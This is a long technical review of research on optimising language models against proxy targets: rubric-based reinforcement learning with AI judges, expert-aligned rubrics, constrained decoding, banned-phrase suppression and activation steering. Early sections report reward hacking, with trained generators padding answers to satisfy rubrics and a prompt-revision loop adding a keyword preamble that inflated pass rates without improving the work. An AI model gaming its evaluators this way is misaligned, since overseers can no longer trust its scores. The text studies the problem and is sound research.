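A rubric score can mislead because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers. A panel of three even stronger models, each from a different company, then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

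Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. On the full HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

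A stronger judge did not fix the rubrics' flaws, however. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights, and most of the gains came on criteria that could be met by including something. A long answer is more likely to include each required point, and an extra false statement may not lower its score. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

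They also found a way to tell when the weak judge had stopped being useful, without consulting the panel. They had the model write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the model could not see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, whereas the training judge's scores were highest at or near the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, although it would not reveal a fault in the rubric.

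Other researchers have tried changing the rubrics or studying how generators exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, which should make it harder for a generator to specialise in particular ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) improves the model that writes the rubrics. After a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the resulting rubrics, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was, in relative terms, 56% higher than before training and 7% higher than with the best rival method. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a generator began to exploit them.

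It is still unclear which kind of rubric works best for human readers. Results from Scale AI and Mahmoud and colleagues favour judging an answer as a whole over adding up separate verdicts, but both rest on AI judges. The AI judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using AI judges for individual criteria, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict overall preferences, where they can differ sharply from people.

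### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Critics often call bad machine-written prose "AI slop", but the term is hard to define. Expert writers who marked faulty passages in news articles and other texts for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) differed on whether a text was slop. AI judges may not recognise it. According to *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), language models rate their own writing above that of Nobel Prize winners. The writer of *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked human paragraphs and AI rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version in 90% of cases. An AI judge preferred the human version in 5%. The 90% figure reflects only one person's taste, but training a generator with this judge would move its writing further from what that person prefers.

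Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment that Meta presented on its research blog in September 2026. Meta's researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of several published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges then compared the replacement with the original, seeing each pair in both orders, and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task and a judge applied it, the AI version scored higher every time.

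Under the rubrics, the original authors tended to lose marks for deliberate omissions, while the models tended to gain them for breadth and fluent wording. An expert may leave the results out of an introduction because they belong later in the paper, but would lose marks if a criterion required the introduction to mention them.

Meta's remedy starts from the assumption that the expert's version is better. A model writes the rubrics by following a set of instructions, and the researchers revised those instructions until the resulting rubrics scored the expert's section above the model's. A trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which they held back to check the results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the paper that followed in October, report that the human sections scored 3.4 on average at the start and the model's 7.6. The human sections moved ahead in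 the fourth round of revision, and ended at 5.0 against 2.7. (The September figures put the final lead at 2.76 points, slightly more than these averages imply.)

Most of the change came from the model's scores, which fell by 4.9 points, while the human scores rose by 1.6. The new rubrics may penalise real faults in the AI sections, harmless habits typical of that model, or both, since either would put the human version ahead. Expert authorship is also a proxy for quality, though probably a better one than breadth.

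The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, using 2,243 sections from 561 papers and a larger Qwen model as the judge. After each round of training, they revised the rubrics again to catch weaknesses in the improved model's writing. They set the score of human writing at 10. After two rounds, the best version of the model had a lowest score of 9.60 across three learned rubrics for paper sections. For stories, training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best leading commercial model tested. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta attributes this partly to the limitations of the Qwen judge.

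GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, so the model could not have benefited from quirks specific to the Qwen judge. But the same procedure produced the rubrics for both training and scoring. Meta acknowledges that the rubrics may still be biased towards its own model, so a score of 9.60 does not mean readers would find the writing nearly as good as an expert's.

### What 38 human judgements can show

Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced the work by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons between the trained model and the same model before training. In 18, the researchers judged sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times.

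Chance is an unlikely explanation. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2, in either direction, would occur about once in 760 tries, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 1 about once in 25,000. The size of the preference is less certain. With 16 wins out of 18, a 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 65% to 99%. These calculations assume independent judgements, which is doubtful if the same person made several.

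Authors are well placed to notice when a section misrepresents their paper. But these authors had also developed the method, and their view of good academic writing may have influenced it. Hiding the labels may not have kept them impartial, because the untrained model tended to turn an introduction into a miniature version of the whole paper, and they could have recognised its output from that.

The more serious limitation is that none of the 38 comparisons set the trained model against the original human text, or against the same model trained on ordinary rubrics. The comparisons are good evidence that the training improved a weak writing model at two tasks, but they do not show that expert-aligned rubrics caused the improvement, or that the results are as good as human writing.

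Meta's approach replaces a misleading target with a better one, but the generator still maximises the new target. Repeatedly revising the rubric lets the researchers correct new exploits, much as Wolf and colleagues did by retraining their reward model. These revisions do not limit how far the generator can exploit the current rubric.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

A judge's verdict can also influence a system without any training. In automatic prompt revision, a second model rewrites the generator's instructions, a program runs the generator again, and the new instructions stay if the score has not fallen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts.

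In one group of tests, the generator had to decide whether a contract clause broke a company's rules, quote the offending words and explain the problem. An AI judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the revising model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the generator's precision in finding defects did not change.

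These percentages come from small samples. None of the tests that scored explanations separately had more than 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be a share of 5, 10 or 15. Because the two rates cover different numbers of explanations, the size of the jump is only a rough guide. The mechanism is still clear, because the preamble is visible in the revised prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a shortcut written into a shared prompt affects every later answer that uses it.

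Wahi also tried to make a judge more reliable by rewriting its rubric. The judge rated code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi counted how often its rating exactly matched a reference rating. Four rounds of changes, including stricter definitions and limits on the score for known defects, lowered the rate from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then left the rubric alone and had the judge write its reasons before its score rather than after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that controlling the order of the output works better than adding advice. The evidence is thin, since the final judge matched the reference on only three more directories than the original, and human experts supplied just 15 of the 54 reference ratings. A tuned AI model supplied the rest.

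Meta had more success with changing what the judge looked for, but it needed only to reverse a ranking between two kinds of text, while Wahi wanted exact agreement on a numerical scale. Wahi's system now has fixed automatic checks that can overrule an AI judge's approval. These checks can detect a broken output format but not an unsound explanation.

### Meaning and voice in revised essays

Two studies from 2026 describe what readers and writers may lose when AI models produce prose. They found that the output of finished commercial models was worse in some ways, but this does not prove that optimising for a proxy was the cause. Proving that would require training otherwise identical models with and without a particular reward.

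Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI model however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily to generate text. Compared with people who had no access, these heavy users were 68.9% more likely to submit an essay that took neither side. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

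The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, which would explain some of the difference even if the model changed no one's argument. An essay that covers both sides would presumably score higher on a rubric that rewards breadth, but the study did not test what caused the neutrality.

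A second experiment avoided the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, each with comments from an expert and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and the comments to three AI models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. The students had made small changes of many kinds, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, towards a region of meaning that none of the human essays occupied.

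In one draft, the student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, so the essays lost much of their first-person experience. Some of the experts' comments asked for changes to the content, but they cannot explain the whole effect, because the models changed the emotional tone even more without seeing them.

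When a writer wants only a grammar check, the edits should always preserve the original meaning, but the models seem to have treated this as one consideration among several.

### Prose that is hard to process

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The table gives invented examples of four of these constructions.

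| Construction | Example | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | The figures the auditors checked were wrong | The figures that the auditors checked were wrong |
| Noun used as a verb | Spreadsheet the costs | Put the costs in a spreadsheet |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | The deadline ate the budget | Meeting the deadline used up the budget |
| Three or more nouns in a row | The customer refund request backlog | The backlog of refund requests from customers |

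Researchers compared conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models with human writing of roughly similar kinds. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most models also put related words further apart and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

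Clark and colleagues translated the AI text into Japanese and back to check whether the subject matter required such wording. The meaning mostly survived, and the difficult constructions generally became less common in conversations and coding sessions. Translation tends to make any text more conventional, so some reduction was to be expected, but text from older Llama models changed much less. The study counted features of the text and did not measure how well people understood it.

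Clark and colleagues suspect training on mathematics and code rather than AI graders. Such training rewards a correct answer whether or not the explanation is readable, and limited space favours compressed wording. In the Olmo family of open models, the difference between the original text and its back-translation grew from the base model to the instruction-following model and was largest in the reasoning model. That fits their explanation, though these models differ in other ways too. The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

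They tested part of the explanation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, for example with or without an optional "that". Some versions of the reward included a length penalty, and some training runs also had a KL penalty.

Without the KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model almost always choose the shorter form, including over 98% of the time for the two constructions with an optional "that". People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for short forms grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. In both cases, the model also began to omit "that" from constructions it had not seen in training. The preference for short forms spread to only one of four unrelated constructions,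 and only without the KL penalty.

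## Banned words and required formats

A length penalty makes long answers less likely, but the generator can still produce them. The strictest targets rule some outputs out completely. For example, a developer can ban a word or require every answer to be a valid file.

### How a mask works

Ordinarily, a program draws each token according to the language model's probabilities. In constrained decoding, the program first works out which tokens could still lead to a legal output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

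new probability of an allowed token = old probability / α,

where α is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The program draws one of the allowed tokens, then works out a new mask for the next step.

Developers often use masks to enforce JSON, a format for passing data between programs. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Without a mask, the model writes {city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}, which a person can understand but a JSON reader rejects because it lacks some quotation marks and has an extra comma. With a mask, the model can write only a quotation mark after the opening brace, and the result is {"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}.

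*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking disallowed tokens at a step gives a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the model's ordinary behaviour, where α is the probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If α was 99%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. If the model was about to write "The answer is" and gave the required brace only 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats, more than choosing the best of 100 answers adds over a whole answer. The brace itself does not change the answer, but everything the model writes afterwards depends on an opening it would hardly ever have chosen.

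### Legal but unlikely sentences

A mask checks whether a legal ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model writes two-word sentences, starting with "Mara" 60% of the time and "Tom" 40%. After "Mara" it writes "whispered" 99% of the time and "yodelled" 1%. After "Tom" it writes "laughed" 90% of the time and "left" 10%. A developer who is tired of "whispered" bans it.

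Both names are legal, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. If the program draws "Mara", the mask removes "whispered" at the second step, and rescaling raises "yodelled" from 1% to 100%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the legal sentences kept the model's own proportions.

| Sentence | No ban | Ban enforced with a mask | Model's own proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
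| Mara whispered | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mara yodelled | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Tom laughed | 36% | 36% | 88.7% |
| Tom left | 4% | 4% | 9.9% |

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in a real model. When the researchers prompted Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s that ended in 1, about 90% of its outputs were correct. They then imposed a grammar, a set of rules that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. The share of correct outputs fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the grammar forced it to finish with 00000.

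Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to produce the proportions in the last column. It multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model's ordinary continuation would be legal, and then rescales. In the example, c is 0.01 for "Mara" and 1 for "Tom", so the weights are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The program now picks "Mara" 1.5% of the time.

A real model has too many possible continuations to compute c exactly. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts by setting c to 1 wherever a legal ending exists, which is the same as ordinary masking. It then lowers its estimates as it draws samples and finds dead ends. After producing "Mara yodelled" once, it would have found that the model gave 99% of its probability after "Mara" to illegal continuations.

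ASAp was tested on 36 programming and parsing problems, with 2,000 samples for each. On one programming problem, the number of correct samples rose from 12 with ordinary masking to 1,588. On another it fell from 363 to 69, because ASAp was still far from the right proportions and the ordinary mask happened to favour the most likely output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, which makes it impractical for most uses. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place, using a reward for the complete output and a KL penalty. Even perfect alignment would only preserve the model's probabilities, which may favour wrong outputs.

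### Required formats and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warned that required formats can harm performance, based on tests of five models that are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems in free text and 75% when asked for JSON, but only 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Formats did less harm in classification tasks and sometimes helped, perhaps because they limited the possible answers.

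One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning. A model writes one token at a time, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

The company .txt, which develops tools for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. In it, Kurt found that one of the worst results came from a prompt that told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" but did not mention JSON or name any fields. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt and tested it with and without a mask. Accuracy on the last-letter task was 77% with the mask and 73% without, whereas Tam and colleagues had reported less than 10% for JSON mode. The 4-point difference is about six of the test's 150 questions and could be chance, but the very low accuracy reported earlier evidently came from the prompt.

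Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Across the six open models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%.

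Asking for a set format seems to do harm by changing how much working the model writes. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Right answers most often became wrong where the length changed the most, whether they got shorter or longer.

Required formats do not always make answers worse. When Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on average than in free text. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. But when a mask enforced the data format XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics dropped by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Its training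 in structured output had probably concentrated on JSON.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about masks. On 500 competition mathematics problems, describing the format in the prompt lowered their six models' scores by at most 5 points, while adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. The results probably differ because Reddy and colleagues' example format has only an answer field, while Lee and colleagues' formats also had a field for reasoning. A model that has only been told about the format can ignore it and show its working, but the mask prevents this. In their example, the masked model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27, the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1, instead of the right answer, 14.

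*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask cannot make the right answer less likely if that answer is legal and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the right token by α, which is never more than 1. But the mask may not make the right answer more likely. If "Tom laughed" is the right answer in the example above, its probability is 36% with or without the mask, and all the probability freed by the ban goes to "Mara yodelled". The theorem also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, and it does not cover masks that restrict the reasoning itself.

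In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, masks generally raised accuracy when the prompt stayed the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that also used knowledge about the answer, for example that it had to contain exactly four letters. Forcing a model to start with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered one model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition by 6.6%.

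### Writing first and formatting afterwards

If a format interferes with reasoning, the model can answer in free text first and convert the answer in a second step. Tam and colleagues found that this did nearly as well as free text alone. In Lee and colleagues' later tests on the open models, the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer produced larger average gains but reduced accuracy more often, with 43 improvements and 11 declines.

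Reddy and colleagues have the model write a draft without a mask, then apply the mask only in the second step. Because the model can see the draft, it already gives the required punctuation a high probability, so α is closer to 1 and the mask distorts the output less. The answer has also been settled in the draft. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% with a mask alone and 39.0% when it wrote a draft first.

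The method did not fully restore free-text performance. On the competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% in free text, 47.6% with a mask alone and 58.6% with a draft and a mask. The other five models also remained below their free-text scores. Some of the remaining gap may come from stricter marking of the formatted answers.

When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, an AI judge rated the writing 5 to 16 points lower on a 100-point scale. Most of the drop remained after a program stripped out the LaTeX commands, so the judge was not simply reacting to their appearance. Letting the models write freely first recovered only part of the loss, leaving a drop of 0.5 to 7 points. A hidden scratchpad did not reliably help, perhaps because models can use it to work out the answer to a mathematics problem but not the wording of an essay.

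Using two steps roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token and the mask is then switched on for the final answer. In the group's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

### Formats that a program must read

A hard target is appropriate when a program has to read the output, because an invalid file is useless however good its contents are. One missing quotation mark makes a JSON file invalid. A soft push towards the format can even be worse than none. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (2026) describes an attempt to nudge a model's internal activity towards JSON, which produced valid output 24.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the untrained base model.

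Output can meet a required format and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", where the schema is the list of required fields and their types. A format rule can also exclude something the developer wanted. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that when a model had tools to call, a JSON mask could block the tokens needed to call them. The output still satisfied the schema, so a format check would not have revealed the problem. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when a mask's rules matched what the code needed, a 2-billion-parameter model benefited more from the mask than a 32-billion-parameter one.

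Other formats are only proxies for quality. A manager may require three bullet points because they usually make a report easier to read, but a clear report with two points is better than one with an invented third. No program will fail if the model writes only two, so there is little reason to enforce the rule with a mask.

### Suppressing overused phrases

Lists of banned phrases are also a stand-in for quality. Most phrases on such lists are tiresome only when they recur. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Google's Gemma 3 12B with human text. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in the model's writing, and the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with minor words removed) about 1,200 times as often.

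The crudest way to stop a model from using a phrase is to ban the phrase's first token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. The method was already unusable with 2,000 banned patterns. With 8,000, writing quality fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, and the text was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

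Paech and colleagues' Antislop Sampler waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token and draws again:

new probability = old probability · 10^(−10s),

where s, the strength of the ban, runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (in effect a total ban). The sampler also discards any token with less than a set fraction of the top token's probability, to keep the text coherent.

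Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2 and the fraction is one tenth. The sampler then divides the word's probability by 100. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user wants an essay about tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, but "Mural" has only about a twentieth of that, so the sampler discards "Mural" and keeps the banned word. In an ordinary story, "tapestry" might have 0.5 and "pattern" 0.2. "Tapestry" then falls to 0.005, which is less than a tenth of 0.2, so the sampler discards it. The same setting therefore removes the word only where there is a good alternative.

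At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary writing but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them, which a total ban would have made impossible. Ordinary stories kept their quality even under a total ban. When the sampler suppressed all 8,000 patterns completely, the writing scored slightly higher than the original model's. Its advantage over the token ban was that it removed only the listed phrases and left alone other words with the same first token. However, it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000.

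Training the model to avoid the phrases removes this drawback. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the first token of the banned phrase and some plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, it might reject "Elara" and accept "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde". Paech and colleagues trained models on these records using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). FTPO stops raising an alternative's score once it is far enough above the rejected token's. It also penalises changes to the model's scores, most strictly for tokens outside the comparison.

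The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 rated writing quality, and the diversity score combines several measures of varied vocabulary.

| Training | Patterns listed | Suppressed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
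| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO reduced quality even with the shortest list, and its vocabulary became much narrower as the list grew. FTPO kept quality almost level throughout, though it suppressed less and lost some diversity at 8,000 patterns. It was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed only 66% of 1,000 patterns. No human readers rated the texts, and AI judges can be poor at recognising stale prose. The suppression rate covers only the listed phrases, so it would not detect another overused name replacing "Elara".

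In a further test on Gemma, FTPO's results depended heavily on its limits. With the default settings, it suppressed 85% of the patterns and scored 67.9 for writing quality. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the point at which the training stops pushing, suppression rose to 98% but quality fell to 19.6. When they instead removed the penalty on changes to the compared tokens, suppression was 95% and quality was 39.7. A much stronger penalty gave the highest quality score, 69.7, but suppressed only 56% of the patterns.

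## Adjustable steering of text and images during generation

The Antislop Sampler makes listed phrases less likely by an adjustable amount while a model is writing. Developers can also steer an unmodified generator towards qualities such as a cheerful tone or a closer match to a prompt, and set the steering strength separately for each output.

### Two ways to steer text

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers:

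steered activations = ordinary activations + α · v,

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. To find v, developers usually run the model on texts with the feature and on texts without it, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If two of the activations average 3 and 1 in cheerful texts and 1 and 2 in neutral ones, the corresponding entries of v are 2 and −1. At a strength of 0.5, the program adds 1 and −0.5 to them at every token. It adds the same amount however cheerful the text already is, so nothing in the formula weakens the push once the text has enough of the feature.

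A language model gives every token it could write next a raw output score, or logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Logit steering changes the scores just before that conversion. Adding 1 to a token's score makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

### Steering towards the style of Don Quixote

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested logit steering with three styles: an English translation of *Don Quixote*, news headlines, and abstracts of papers from the preprint server arXiv. For each style, Ahmed built n-gram tables, which record how often a token occurs by itself, after a given token, or after a given pair of tokens. During generation, the program changed the scores as follows:

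new score = old score + λ · Σ wₙ · log Pₙ(token | preceding tokens).

Here Pₙ is the token's probability in the table for sequences of n tokens, the weights wₙ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and λ is the steering strength, from 0 to 1.

TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued 20 prompts at each strength. Ahmed measured fluency by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

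With the *Don Quixote* tables, perplexity under the original TinyLlama improved from 43.4 without steering to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1, but exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. The match to the style, which Ahmed measured as perplexity under the n-gram tables, also improved at 0.1, from 4,751 to 3,578. No other setting improved this match for any of the three styles. With the arXiv tables, fluency broke down at a strength of 0.15, with perplexity above 6,000. Ahmed suggests that n-grams can capture the consistent habits of a single author better than a mixture of many authors. Asking for Cervantes's style in the prompt worked much better than steering at any strength, with a perplexity of 7.58 and a much closer match to the style.

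The published formula may be another reason for the failures. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula lowers the score of every token in the tables and leaves other tokens' scores unchanged. Suppose the last word was "thou", and the tables give "art" probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. At full strength, "art" loses about 1 point, while a word that is not in the tables loses nothing. If the program followed the formula exactly, stronger steering could push the model away from the style's own vocabulary. With the headline tables, the share of generated tokens that were common in real headlines did fall, from 83% without steering to 45% at a strength of 0.9. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well better-designed logit steering would work.

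Perplexity can also mislead. For one prompt, steering at 0.4 produced a passage that kept repeating the same sentences about rain, salt and sun. Its perplexity was 1.4, better than the 1.9 of the coherent unsteered story, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Its style score was better too, so a developer who chose the steering strength for this prompt by these two measures would have picked the repetitive passage.

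### Human ratings of steered emotion

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked people to judge activation steering. They built a vector for each of six emotions from labelled Reddit comments by subtracting the average activations for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. They added the vectors to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Higher strengths had often produced badly degraded text in preliminary tests. The 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of emotional intensity and comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

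The table shows the average intensity of the target emotion, and how much comprehensibility fell relative to the other emotions.

| Target emotion | Intensity, no steering | Intensity, strength 0.35 | Loss of comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | Large |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | Medium |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | Slight |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | Slight |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | Medium |
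| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | Large |

For disgust, fear, anger and surprise, comprehensibility stayed fairly stable up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined. The joy rating peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, so the last increase made the text less joyful. Steering towards surprise made the text harder to understand without making it more surprising. No single strength suits all six emotions, and Diallo and colleagues recommend setting it separately for each. They add that the right value also depends on how many layers receive the vector.

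Readers also noticed side effects that an automatic emotion classifier mostly missed. Steering towards anger also led readers to see more disgust and sadness, and steering towards fear led them to see more sadness. The classifier detected some of the extra disgust in the angry texts, but its ratings for emotions other than the target generally stayed level or fell. A developer who relied on the classifier would have thought the steering was more precise than it was.

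### Which traits can be steered coherently

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown compared 36 writing traits in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they searched for the layer and steering strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. AI judges scored both the trait and coherence, using only five questions per setting.

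Even with this tuning, some traits barely appeared or made the output incoherent. Six traits were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least steerable in both: rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer format and conditional expressions. Emoji worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

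Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble the model's usual habits. A formal tone can influence almost every word, but rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so a vector that pushes equally at every token is poorly suited to it.

A steering strength that works well for one task may also fail on another. The researchers tuned the vectors on short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, though tweet style became much stronger. When they applied several vectors together, each trait became weaker, and no method of combining the vectors avoided the trade-off between trait strength and coherence.

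### Guidance in image models

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard way to make a diffusion model follow a label or prompt more closely. An earlier method used a separate image classifier to push each half-formed image towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans instead trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the label, by leaving the label out of a random share of the training examples. At each step of generation, the program runs the network both ways and combines the two predictions:

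guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z).

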